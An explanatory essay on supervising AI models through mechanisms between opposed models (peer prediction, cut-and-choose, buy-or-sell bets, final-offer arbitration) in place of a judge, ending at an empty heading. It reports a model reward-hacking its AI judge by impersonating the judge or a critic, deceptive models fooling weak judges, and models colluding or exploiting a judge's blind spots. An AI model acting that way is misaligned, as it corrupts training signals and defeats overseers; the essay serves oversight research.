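# Supervising AI by agreement between opposed models, without a judge

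## Why agreement between opposed models might replace a judge

Much of a language model's training consists of grading. A person or a second model rates the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rater is a judge, meaning any person or model whose verdict on an answer determines what the parties receive for it. Scalable oversight methods supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check directly. Many of these methods are meant to improve the judge, for instance by adding a critic who points out mistakes. Another group of proposals is meant to reduce reliance on the judge. The supervisor puts one question to two models whose interests conflict, sets their rewards so that a model earns a lower reward for a false report, and relies on what the two agree on.

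### How a judge fails

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method, is limited because it relies on a person's ability to judge whether an output is correct or valuable. If the judge cannot tell a correct output from one that only looks correct, a model that knows more than the judge can get the same high rating for either.

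Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in an experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the judge is itself a model.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They sampled the judge's verdict on each solution eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. The problems had ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of what any party reports, but the researchers used it only for measurement and not in this training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

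The judge's ratings then kept rising while the share of correct final answers on held-out problems fell from a peak of about 73%. The model had learned to insert commentary impersonating the judge or an opposing critic. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Someone watching only the ratings would have seen steady improvement and, without an answer key, could not have known when to stop training.

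People make similar mistakes even when no model has been trained against them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, lines of code that state what a function's output must satisfy. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, which is about chance. Their confidence was roughly four out of five in both cases. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation did. The functions were simple enough for an online survey, so the programmers' errors can't be explained by code too advanced for people to understand.

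Weak judges often err towards accepting wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Hearing a model defend its answer made judges more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. (One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rejected too many correct answers when it saw them without a defence.) Wrongful acceptance is the worse mistake in training because it rewards flawed reasoning, while wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. If the stronger model is actively deceptive, a weak judge can do more harm than good. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) found that model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

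### Two reports and no answer key

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether a program has a flaw but can't tell by reading it. Two models, A and B, each examine the program and report "flaw" or "no flaw". Before they look, the chance of a flaw is 50%. Each model has a signal, meaning its private evidence about the correct answer, which here is whatever it found by reading the code. Each signal is right 80% of the time, whether or not the program is flawed. For now, assume the models err independently, so a mistake by A doesn't change the chance that B is also mistaken.

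If both models report their signals honestly, they both report a flaw with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on a flawed program and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on a sound one. When both report a flaw, the program is therefore flawed with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

| Honest reports | How often | Chance that the program has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Both "flaw" | 34% | 94% |
| Both "no flaw" | 34% | 6% |
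| One of each | 32% | 50% |

The supervisor's overall accuracy does not improve. Someone who accepts every agreed answer and tosses a coin for the rest will be right 80% of the time, the same as using A alone. But the second model lets the supervisor separate the 68% of programs where the answer is fairly safe from the 32% where the supervisor knows no more than at the start and can send the program elsewhere.

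All of that depends on the models being honest, and the supervisor cannot tell from the reports whether they are. Suppose both models reverse their signals, saying "flaw" when they see none and "no flaw" when they see one. They still agree on 68% of programs and still split evenly between the two answers, and the middle column of the table does not change, but an agreed answer is now wrong 94% of the time. If both models instead say "no flaw" to everything, agreement rises to 100% and the supervisor learns nothing.

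Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, works out what logic alone can establish from experts' reports, without assuming that the experts are honest or independent. When two experts disagree, they cannot both be perfect; when they agree completely, no combination of scores is ruled out. If A and B disagree on 32 of 100 programs, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 32. Together they make at least 32 errors, so at least one model is wrong on 16 or more programs. The supervisor can therefore prove that at least one model is no more than 84% accurate. The 68 agreements prove nothing about accuracy, since both models could be wrong on every one.

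So a supervisor can treat disagreement as a warning, but agreement is reassuring only if the supervisor has some reason to think that the models are reporting what they see. The proposals are attempts to provide that reason through the models' incentives.

### Paying for reports

A mechanism is a set of rules for what each party may report or do, and what each receives as a result. What a language model receives is usually a reward in training. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, also allow a looser reading, in which a model has "preferences" if its choices are coherent enough to describe as though it were maximising something. Neither reading requires the model to want anything in the way a person does.

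The simplest mechanism for the flawed program gives each model a reward of 1 if the reports match and 0 if they do not. Suppose A's signal is "flaw" and B is honest. B's signal will also be "flaw" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so A's average reward is 0.68 for an honest report and 0.32 for a false one. The same holds for B. Honest reporting by both is therefore an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium in which every party reports its signal honestly is called a truthful equilibrium.

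Besides the honest equilibrium, this mechanism has an uninformative one, in which the reports don't depend on the signals. If B always reports "no flaw", A's best reply is to report the same whatever A has seen, and each then scores 1 every time, which is more than they would score by being honest. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, proved that every mechanism of this kind with a finite list of possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium. One common remedy is to make the honest equilibrium the natural one to settle on. Another is the spot check, in which the supervisor compares a small, randomly chosen share of answers with ground truth.

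A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each party's best strategy, given that the others are honest too. Economists usually want this in a strict form, where honesty does better than every alternative. Waggoner and Chen point out that a flat fee satisfies the loose form, since no one gains by lying, but gives no one a reason to tell the truth. Because AI agents carry out actions as well as answer questions, Bergemann and colleagues also require that an agent do best by reporting honestly and then following the mechanism's recommendation. The rules must also deter an agent from lying first and then disobeying.

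Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a mechanism has this property. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the model says. That judge would be very accurate with today's mostly truthful models, even though it provides no oversight. They propose measuring instead how much higher a model scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. For the trusting judge, the difference is zero. For the matching rule above, it is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 if the other model is honest, and zero or negative if the other model has settled on a fixed answer.

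Payment rules based only on the reports also have a limit. Suppose B cannot read the programming language and so has no signal. B's reports then follow the same pattern for flawed and sound programs, so whichever report pays A best when A has seen a flaw also pays A best when A has seen none. Waggoner and Chen generalise this into an impossibility theorem: no mechanism can make truth-telling strictly best in all settings unless its payments use some knowledge of what the parties know. The alternative is to accept a mechanism that works only in some settings, by assuming that the parties' information has a convenient structure. In the flawed-program example, the supervisor knows the prior and the 80%, which is already a lot to know. The theorem causes the most difficulty when an expert is paired with a novice, because comparing their reports cannot reward the expert for knowing more than the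 novice.

### What stands in for the verdict

A game is zero-sum when one party's gain always equals the other's loss. In debate, the familiar case in AI safety, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge's votes divide the reward between them. Models this completely opposed have no common interest in deceiving the supervisor, but they also have none in reaching agreement. If they fail to agree, each gets what is called its disagreement outcome. In a zero-sum game, two parties with the same expectations can never both prefer a deal to that outcome, because whatever one gains over it, the other loses. A supervisor who wants them to settle must therefore give both something to lose if they don't, so the "opposed" models in these proposals are often only partly opposed. That shared stake also creates an opportunity for collusion, where the parties coordinate on reports that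 benefit both at the supervisor's expense.

Four mechanisms, or families of them, put something else where the judge's verdict would be:

- Cut-and-choose relies on the other party's choice: one model divides the matter into options, and the other takes the option it prefers.
- Final-offer arbitration relies on the threat of a verdict, since each model submits a proposal and a judge must adopt one of the two unchanged if they do not settle first.
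- Peer prediction relies on correlation between reports, and pays a model according to how well its report helps to predict the other's.
- Coupled rewards make each model's payoff depend on both models' actions, so that what one does changes what the other stands to gain.

All of these methods do without a judge only to a degree. Arbitration keeps a judge in reserve, and peer prediction needs someone to supply the probabilities that link one report to another. Qiu and colleagues get these probabilities from a third model, which may be much weaker. Bergemann and colleagues assume the designer already knows what each type of agent believes about the others.

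### Who thinks this will work

Those two groups are the clearest advocates of the view that agreement can be made truthful by design. The economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris hold that a supervisor can discipline AI agents through incentives without understanding how the agents work inside, much as an auctioneer can raise revenue without knowing how the bidders' brains work. Qiu, Carroll and Allen focus on language models and argue that suitable scoring makes honest and informative answers the best policy even when supervision is weak.

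A second camp keeps the judge but tries to shrink the judge's task. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this approach, called debate, in 2018, and Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. continue it. They hope that two opposed models will reduce a large question to a dispute small enough for a weak judge to settle, such as one step of a proof or one input on which a program fails.

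The third view is that capable enough models will collude whatever the design. Eliezer Yudkowsky is its best-known proponent. On this view, systems far more capable than people would find it easier to cooperate with one another than to stay honest with a supervisor. Eric Drexler disagrees in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, arguing that collusion among question-answering systems, even superintelligent ones, "can readily be avoided".

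## Cut-and-choose: one party divides, the other picks

Two people can share a cake without measuring it if one cuts and the other takes the piece that looks better. The cutter gets what the chooser leaves, so a cutter who divides the cake unevenly risks getting the worse piece. Crawford (1983), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, observes that this procedure, also known as divide-and-choose, seems impartial, needs little cooperation and costs almost nothing to run. It is also the best case for replacing a judge's verdict with an opponent's choice, because each party can protect itself without knowing anything about the other.

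### Why each party can secure half

*Fair and Square*, a paper on cake-cutting, traces the usual standard of fairness to the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus. He required that each of n people get a piece that they value at 1/n of the whole or more, which is at least half when there are two people.

Each party can secure at least half the cake by their own valuation. If each values the whole cake at 1, and the values of the two pieces add up to the value of the whole, then at least one piece must be worth 1/2 or more to the chooser, however the cutter cuts. The cutter can make two pieces that they value at exactly 1/2 each, and so gets 1/2 whichever piece the chooser takes. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2022), in *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences*, give the same proof for a collection of divisible goods, where the cutter only needs to split every item in half.

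This guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium, because each party secures half even if the other is confused or spiteful. No uninformative equilibrium like the matching rule's threatens that half. The owner of the cake rewards the parties with the cake itself and doesn't need to know what they know, whereas the designer of a payment rule does under Waggoner and Chen's impossibility theorem.

### What an observer learns from the cut

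A supervisor wants information as well as a fair division, but the cut does not always reveal much about the cutter. Crawford showed that a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes does best by making the *chooser* indifferent between the pieces rather than by playing safe.

Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. The cutter values the chocolate half at 0.8 and the vanilla half at 0.2, while the chooser values them at 0.4 and 0.6. The cutter puts five sixths of the vanilla in one pile and everything else in the other. Both piles are worth 0.5 to the chooser, so adding slightly more vanilla to the first pile will make the chooser take it. The cutter keeps the other pile, which is worth about 0.83 to the cutter. An observer who understood the game could work out the chooser's valuation from that cut, but would learn little about the cutter's.

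Neither party envies the other's piece in this outcome, but Nicolò and Yu point out in *Strategic Divide and Choose* (2006) that the chooser envies the cutter's role. Which role is better depends on what the cutter knows. When each side's tastes are private, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser find under fairly mild assumptions that the chooser does better if there are few goods to divide and the cutter does better if there are many. In the laboratory study *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018), subjects tried to manipulate the procedures to their advantage, and did so more as the experiment went on.

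Crawford shows that the cutter's advantage disappears when both parties have the same preferences. A cut that makes the chooser indifferent then makes the cutter indifferent too, so an observer can infer that the two pieces are equal in value without appraising either. This case is the useful one for oversight because two models estimating whether a program has a flaw are estimating the same thing, and any difference between their estimates comes from their evidence rather than their preferences.

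Seabed mining is a real example of cut-and-choose in which both parties value the goods in roughly the same way. The International Seabed Authority (2024) requires a developed state that wants to explore for metal-bearing nodules to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. The applicant gets one part and the Authority reserves the other, mainly for developing countries. The Authority also checks the division. The applicant must hand over survey data, which a commission of independent experts uses to verify that the parts are equal before recommending which to reserve. This check makes sense if the Authority knows the area mainly through the applicant's surveys, because an applicant could then keep the better part by making the poorer one look richer. For polymetallic sulphides, another type of deposit, applicants struggled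 to collect enough data to identify two equal sites. The Authority let them offer a stake in a joint venture instead, and every applicant has done so.

### Naming a price when one side knows more

Business partners use a version of cut-and-choose for firms they can't divide. Under a "Texas shootout" clause, one partner names a price, and the other must either buy the first partner's share or sell their own at that price. Suppose two equal partners both know that the firm is worth v to whoever owns it outright, and one names a price p for a half share. The namer ends up with v − p if the other sells and with p if the other buys. The other partner gets the rest of v in each case, so they will choose the larger amount and leave the namer the smaller. The namer therefore does best by setting the price at v/2, and an outsider who sees that price can double it to learn what the firm is worth.

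*Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) quotes the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote that the prospect of having to buy or sell "keeps the first mover honest". *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) adds a reason for courts to use the procedure. The owners of a private firm may know its value best, with no outside market to consult. A court dividing such a firm is in much the same position as a supervisor with a program they can't follow.

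But the argument assumed that both partners know v. When only the namer knows it, Brooks and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the price still reveals the firm's value exactly. The other partner learns the value from the price, is indifferent between buying and selling, and with equal stakes does each half the time. The namer's average payoff is then ½p + ½(v − p) = v/2, *whatever p is*. The namer therefore does equally well by lying or telling the truth, which is the same weakness a flat fee has. So Brooks and colleagues also find equilibria in which the namer quotes the same average price for every firm and the price reveals nothing.

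If the uninformed partner names the price, it can only reflect the firm's average value. The informed partner then buys if the firm is worth more and sells if it is worth less. In Landeo and Spier's numerical example, a firm is worth between $400 and $1,000, with all values equally likely, plus $200 once one person owns it. The uninformed partner names $450 for a half share and expects to end up with $375, while the informed partner expects $525. An observer learns nothing new from the price, but the informed partner's choice shows whether the firm's value is above or below average. Landeo and Spier conclude that the better-informed partner should name the price. A Canadian judge took the same view in the 2010 case *Kinzie v. Dells*, writing that courts normally order the party best placed to value the business to make the first offer.

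R. Preston McAfee's *Amicable divorce* (1992) analyses the case where partners also differ in what the firm is worth to them personally. According to the summary in Van Essen and Wooders's *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (2024), the firm can go to the partner who values it less, and naming the price is a disadvantage. In the later paper's own example, each partner's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A namer who values the firm at 0.9 could play safe by quoting 0.45, but does better on average by quoting 0.35. One who values it at 0.1 quotes 0.15 instead of 0.05. Both move the price towards the middle of the range in which the other partner's half-value lies. An observer can work out the namer's value from the price only by knowing how the partners' values are distributed.

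People who have a choice tend to avoid the procedure. Brooks and colleagues let 116 student subjects either name a buy-or-sell price or make an ordinary take-it-or-leave-it offer. When both sides knew the firm's value, only 6–9% of offers were buy-or-sell. When only one did, the share was 16% if the uninformed partner made the offer and 28–38% if the informed partner did. An ordinary offer lets the proposer try for most of the gain from breaking up, whereas a buy-or-sell price tends to split it. Carlsberg, for instance, didn't use the shootout clause in its Russian brewing venture with Scottish & Newcastle. It instead joined with Heineken to bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle, whose managers complained that Carlsberg wanted the venture "on the cheap".

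Landeo and Spier tested compulsory price-naming in a smaller experiment with 36 subjects. When the informed partner had to name a price, 28% of rounds ended in an exactly equal split. When either partner could name it, nobody did in 24% of rounds, and only 10% of the rest ended equally. An exactly equal split is a strict test, since any error in the price can make the split unequal. A developer training AI models can make naming compulsory and decide which model does it, so reluctance to name a price matters less there, but making one model as well informed as the other is much harder.

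### A bet on a claim

The shootout suggests a way to test a claim, using a contract that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Model A names a price p, and model B must either buy the contract from A or sell it to A at that price.

Suppose both models think the claim has probability q of being true. The contract is then worth q on average, so B expects to gain q − p by buying and p − q by selling. B picks whichever is positive and expects to gain |q − p|, and A expects to lose the same amount. A avoids an expected loss only if the price p equals q.

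For example, let q = 0.7 and suppose A names 0.5. B buys. B gains 0.5 if the claim is true and loses 0.5 if it is false, for an average of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. Other prices give:

| A's price | B's best choice | B's expected gain and A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Buy | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | Buy | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | Either | 0 |
| 0.8 | Sell | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | Sell | 0.2 |

The supervisor can read the models' shared belief from the price without judging the claim. Unlike the informed party who names the price in the shootout, A has a strict incentive to be accurate here, because B has enough information to punish an error in either direction.

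If the beliefs differ, A can exploit the difference, as Crawford's cutter does. Suppose A puts the probability at 0.9 and knows that B puts it at 0.7. A names 0.71, B sells, and A expects a profit of 0.19. The supervisor then learns from the stronger model's price only what B, the weaker model, believes. B may suspect that A knows more and treat the price as evidence. The situation is then the same as the shootout with an informed namer, where A may have no reason to prefer an honest price to any other.

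### Who settles the bet?

Whoever gets a piece of cake or a firm benefits from it directly, without anyone having to decide on a payout. Brooks and colleagues assume that a firm's value is "non-contractible", meaning that no contract can make payments depend on it, but the shootout still works because the winner keeps the profits. In contrast, a contract on the claim "this program has a flaw" is worth nothing until someone or something decides whether to pay out.

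If nobody checks whether the claim is true, and the rules reward the models only according to the price and B's choice, the game is the same whether the claim is true or false. Any equilibrium in one case is therefore an equilibrium in the other. The truth can affect the outcome only through the models' private signals, which is why designers of peer prediction schemes try to settle such bets by comparing reports.

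Now suppose a person settles the contract, which pays 1 if that person *declares* the claim true. If the probability of that declaration is h, B expects to gain |h − p|, so A's best price is h, whatever either model believes about the claim itself.

The price two models agree on can differ widely from their confidence in a claim. The Python programmers whom Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. If one of these programmers settled a contract on the claim "this assertion is correct", two models certain that it was correct would arrive at a price of 0.74, and two models certain that it was incorrect would arrive at 0.51. A supervisor could mistake the price of 0.51 for a sign that the models were unsure.

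A supervisor who knew both error rates could rescale the price, treating 0.51 as "certainly false" and 0.74 as "certainly true". But that works only if every incorrect assertion is equally likely to fool the programmers. Models that can predict which incorrect assertions people will accept would price them near 1. The judge's mistakes then still affect the result, although the judge now comes in at the end of the process, and the bet gives a model that can influence the verdict a reason to do so.

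Some contracts can be settled without anyone's opinion. A dated event can settle a forecast, and running a program can settle a claim about its output. The supervisor can also use spot checks, settling one contract in 50 against ground truth and cancelling the rest. In the example above, A's expected loss from naming 0.5 then falls from 0.2 to 0.004, but multiplying the stakes by 50 restores it. Naming an honest price is still A's best choice as long as neither model can tell which contracts the supervisor will check. Spot checks make expensive checking affordable, but they can't settle claims that nobody can check. Prover-estimator debate, in which one model assigns probabilities to the steps of an argument and the other disputes them, keeps a human judge to settle the smallest steps.

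### Opening all the copies but one

Cryptographers use "cut-and-choose" for a related procedure that relies on random selection. Suppose a bank agrees to sign a digital £10 note for a customer without seeing its serial number, so that the bank can't later trace the spending. The bank needs to be sure the hidden note isn't for £1,000.

1. The customer prepares n notes with different serial numbers, and seals each one with a cryptographic commitment, which hides the contents and prevents the customer from changing them later.
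2. The bank picks n − 1 of them at random, and the customer has to open those.
3. If every opened note is for £10, the bank signs the last one unseen. If any is not, the bank refuses and may fine the customer.

A customer who includes one bad note succeeds only if the bank leaves that note sealed, which has probability 1/n. Including two bad notes always fails, because the bank opens at least one of them. With 100 notes, a single bad one escapes 1% of the time. Passing off a £1,000 note as a £10 one would gain the customer £990, and getting caught would mean a fine of F. The fraud loses money on average if 0.99 × F is more than 0.01 × £990, which is true for any fine above £10.

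The bank could learn something reliable about a note it never saw only because anyone who opens a note can tell whether it is for £10. The procedure establishes that the sealed copy probably follows the same rule as the opened ones, and the inspector must be able to verify that rule. If the copies were programs and the inspector couldn't recognise a certain kind of flaw, a dishonest programmer would put that flaw in all 100 and pass every time. If the inspector had a 49% chance of recognising the flaw, and would judge identical flaws identically, the programmer would pass 51% of the time, however many copies there were.

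Cut-and-choose also requires many copies of the thing being checked. The bank can demand 100 notes because notes are easy to produce and interchangeable, but a claim that a particular program has a flaw doesn't have 99 equivalents that could be opened and checked.

### Which AI tasks fit

The cake version suits agents dividing something they will use themselves. Two agents with separate assignments could split a budget of computing time this way, if each one's reward depends on finishing its own work. No supervisor would need to estimate how much the time is worth to each agent.

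Bets suit claims that an event or an automated check will settle, such as whether a server will fail this week, whether a function crashes on any input from a stated list, or whether a proof passes a formal proof checker. They are most useful when settling the claim takes a lot of time or resources, since the supervisor can act on the price in the meantime. If checking takes a second, the supervisor doesn't need the bet.

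Opening a random sample suits bulk work in which a person can check any one item but not all of them. Suppose a model copies 10,000 invoices into a database and the supervisor compares 60 with the originals. If 5% of the entries are wrong, the chance that all 60 look right is about 0.95^60, or 5%. Sampling therefore protects well against general carelessness but poorly against a model that falsifies one invoice, because the supervisor has only a 0.6% chance of opening it. The bank had much better odds because it opened nearly everything and threw away what it opened, which a company can't do with invoices it has to pay.

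A claim such as "this training plan will produce an honest model" meets none of these conditions. The models don't receive the claim's value themselves, nobody can verify it by inspection, and the supervisor may have to rely on the answer before events show whether it was right.

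## Final-offer arbitration: settling before a judge chooses

When no event, automated check or random sample can settle a question, a supervisor may have to keep a judge. Final-offer arbitration keeps one but aims to make the judge's intervention rare. It is a procedure for disputes over a number, such as a wage. Each side submits one offer, and if the two sides don't agree, the judge, called the arbitrator, must adopt one of the offers unchanged.

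Stevens (1966), in *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?*, proposed final-offer arbitration to make the parties moderate their demands and settle. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any award. According to Gibbons (1988), in *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration*, Stevens had noticed that arbitrators sometimes seemed to split the difference between the offers. An employer and a union who expect this have a reason to exaggerate and to save their concessions for the arbitrator. If the arbitrator must instead choose one of the two offers, an exaggerated offer will probably lose, and the side that made it will have to accept the other's offer in full.

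Stevens was partly right about arbitrators. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found that the offers influence arbitrators' awards, but that arbitrators rely less on the offers and more on the facts of the case when the offers are far apart. US baseball has used final-offer arbitration for players' salaries since the 1970s. Since 2022 a federal law has also applied it to bills from doctors outside a patient's insurance network, as Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*.

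### What each side offers

Suppose models A and B disagree about a program's security score, the percentage of a long list of attacks that the program would withstand. Running all the attacks would take months. B's reward equals the final score and A's equals 100 minus the final score, so B argues for a high score and A for a low one.

Let z be the score that the judge privately prefers. Neither model knows z, but both know how likely each value is. F(z) is the chance that the judge's preferred score is z or lower, and f(z) is the corresponding density. A offers a and B offers a higher score b. The judge picks the closer offer, so A wins if z is below the midpoint, M = (a + b)/2. The expected score is then

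a × F(M) + b × [1 − F(M)].

If B raises its offer by a small amount d, B gains d whenever its offer wins, which has probability 1 − F(M). But the midpoint also rises by d/2. B's chance of winning therefore falls by f(M) × d/2, and each lost case costs B the whole gap, b − a. B does best where the gain and the loss are equal:

1 − F(M) = (b − a) × f(M)/2.

A faces the same trade-off when lowering a, which gives

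F(M) = (b − a) × f(M)/2.

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(M) must be 1/2. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median m of the judge's preferred scores, and the gap between the offers is 1/f(m). *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (Farber, 1980) derived this equilibrium, and *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) worked out when it exists. The rule does not bring the offers together at the median, hence the second paper's subtitle, "There is no Median Convergence".

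If the judge's preferred score follows a normal distribution with median 60 and standard deviation 10, the density at the median is about 0.04. The offers are then about 25 points apart, at 47.5 and 72.5. Now suppose the dispute is over the probability that a program has a flaw, and the judge is equally likely to prefer any value from 0 to 1. The density is 1 throughout, so the offers are 0 (a flaw is impossible) and 1 (a flaw is certain), although the procedure was meant to encourage moderation.

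The derivation does not use the program's true score, so the offers depend on what the models expect the judge to prefer. If both models know that the program would withstand only 30% of the attacks, but expect the judge's preferred score to centre on 60, they still offer 47.5 and 72.5.

Farber also found that the side that dislikes risk more makes the more moderate offer and is more likely to win. In *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, Kong, Silveira and Tang estimate that this happened in pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and firefighters. The unions disliked risk more than the towns did, and this raised the average award in cases that reached an arbitrator. One side's record of wins is therefore weak evidence that its claims are more accurate.

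### What a settlement depends on

Someone who dislikes risk would rather have a certain 60 than an even chance of 47.5 or 72.5. For people, this dislike of risk is the main reason to settle. Farber showed that greater uncertainty about the arbitrator widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to a verdict. It also pushes their offers further apart, so the verdict is more extreme if talks fail.

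Training usually maximises a model's *average* reward, and the gamble has the same average as the certain 60. A supervisor who wants models to settle may therefore have to penalise them for using the judge. With a penalty of 5 points each, B would accept any score above 55 and A any score below 65.

The mathematician John Nash's bargaining formula predicts where in that range they will settle. Let S be the total reward that a settlement has to share out, and let d_A and d_B be the disagreement outcomes, which here are what each model expects from the judge after paying the fee. Each model gets its disagreement outcome plus half of the surplus that settling creates, so B gets

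d_B + ½ × (S − d_A − d_B).

In the example, S is 100, d_B is 60 − 5 = 55, and d_A is 40 − 5 = 35. The surplus is 10, so B gets 55 plus half the surplus, and the models settle on a score of 60. They would settle on 60 whether the program's true score was 30 or 90, provided they expected the same verdict. The true score can change the settlement only by changing the disagreement outcomes or the surplus.

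The supervisor can make the disagreement outcomes depend on the truth by improving the hearing. Suppose the judge would run a random sample of the attacks before choosing. The models would then expect a verdict near 30 for the weak program and would settle near 30 to avoid the fee. The judge would run the sample only if they failed to settle. This is the best case for final-offer arbitration as oversight, because a slow and expensive but accurate hearing can influence many answers while rarely taking place. Debate tries to improve the verdict by confining the judge to a small sub-question. If the hearing would leave the judge no better informed, the models' agreement only saves the judge's time.

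The surplus can also depend on the truth. Suppose the supervisor spot-checks settlements and deducts from each model, on average, two points for every point between the settled score and the true one. B then gains one point and loses two for each point by which the settlement exceeds the true score, and A does the same for each point by which it falls short. Both would therefore prefer the true score to any other settlement. But B can still refuse to settle. If the true score is 30, B gets 30 from an honest settlement and expects 55 from the judge. To make B settle, the supervisor would have to raise the fee above 30 points or apply the same deduction to errors in the judge's award.

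### Judges who learn from the offers

So far the arbitrator has treated the offers only as options to choose between. Gibbons considers an arbitrator who also treats them as evidence, knowing that the employer and the union understand the state of their workplace better than he does. The arbitrator also investigates and forms his own rough estimate of the right wage.

In the security example, suppose both models know that the true score is 30. The judge's own reading is right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The models expect the reading to centre on 30, so A offers 17.5 and B offers 42.5. The judge infers from the midpoint that the models believe the score is 30, then adopts A's offer if the reading is below 30 and B's if it is above.

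B could try to mislead the judge with a higher offer, which would raise the midpoint and therefore the judge's estimate. But the judge's reading would still centre on 30, so B's offer would win less often. In equilibrium this loss cancels the gain. The judge's reading doesn't have to be precise. If its standard deviation were 20, the offers would be about 5 and 55, but their midpoint would still be 30.

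Gibbons also proves that this game has no equilibrium in which the arbitrator learns nothing from the offers. Even if the arbitrator ignored them as evidence, each side would base its offer on its forecast of the arbitrator's reading. That forecast depends on what the side knows about the truth, so the offers would reveal that knowledge. Conventional arbitration does have such an equilibrium, because the offers are only suggestions. Both sides make random offers, and the arbitrator disregards them.

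The result depends on the judge's errors being unpredictable. Suppose the judge overlooks a certain kind of weakness and reads programs that have it 20 points too high, and only the models know this. If a program deserves about 30, the models expect a reading of about 50, so their offers centre on 50 and the judge infers the wrong score. Models that have practised against the same judge many times could well learn such a pattern. Gibbons also assumes that the two sides have the same information, but accepts that in practice their beliefs would probably differ.

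Gibbons describes another scheme that makes better use of a weak judge. Each side states what it knows. If the statements differ, the arbitrator compares both with the reading, and the side with the less plausible statement pays the other a large sum. If the reading is at all correlated with what the parties know, a large enough payment makes honesty the only equilibrium.

Suppose the true score is 30, the reading has a standard deviation of 20, and the payment is 100 points. If A says 30 and B says 50, B's statement is closer to the reading only when the reading exceeds 40, which happens about 31% of the time. B loses about 38 points on average, more than the 20 it could gain by moving the score from 30 to 50. A real arbitrator may be unable to promise such payments in advance, but a developer who sets the training reward can build them in.

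Kong and colleagues looked for this kind of learning in real disputes. New Jersey used final-offer arbitration by default for police and fire pay until 1996, when it switched to conventional arbitration. They used the earlier cases to estimate how the parties and arbitrators behaved, and simulated how the later cases would have gone under the old rule. The expected gap between the offers was more than twice as large under conventional arbitration, and the offers in final-offer arbitration gave the arbitrator information more than twice as precise.

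Even so, conventional awards came closer to the ideal wage, as New Jersey law defines it. Conventional arbitrators had worse information but could choose any award, and that freedom more than made up for the loss. A supervisor of AI models doesn't face quite the same choice, because it could reward the models according to the winning offer but use the midpoint of the two offers as the estimate it acts on.

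### Combined arbitration

In *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986), Brams and Merrill changed the rule to bring the offers together. If the arbitrator's preferred award lies between the two offers, the arbitrator picks the closer offer, as before. If it lies outside them, the arbitrator imposes that award.

In the normal example, with offers at 47.5 and 72.5, B wins half the time under the ordinary rule. If B raises its offer slightly, it gains half of the increase on average but loses the same amount by winning less often. Under the combined rule, B receives its own offer only when the judge's preferred score is between 60 and 72.5, which happens about 39% of the time. When the judge's score is above 72.5, B gets that score instead of its own offer. Raising the offer now loses B more than it gains, so B does better to lower its offer, and A does better to raise its own. Brams and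 Merrill proved that both offers converge on the median if the distribution of the judge's preferred scores is symmetric with a single peak.

However, the offers converge on 60, the median of the judge's opinion. If the true score is 30, two models that both offer 60 have agreed only on what the judge is likely to think.

In *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, Dickinson (2004) had 48 pairs of students bargain over a number that determined how they split $2. A computer drew the arbitrator's preferred award from a normal distribution. The theory predicted final offers of 425 and 575 under final-offer arbitration, and 500 from both sides under combined arbitration, but the offers did not differ significantly between the two rules. Disputes were most common under combined arbitration, though not significantly more common than under final-offer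 arbitration.

### How often people settle

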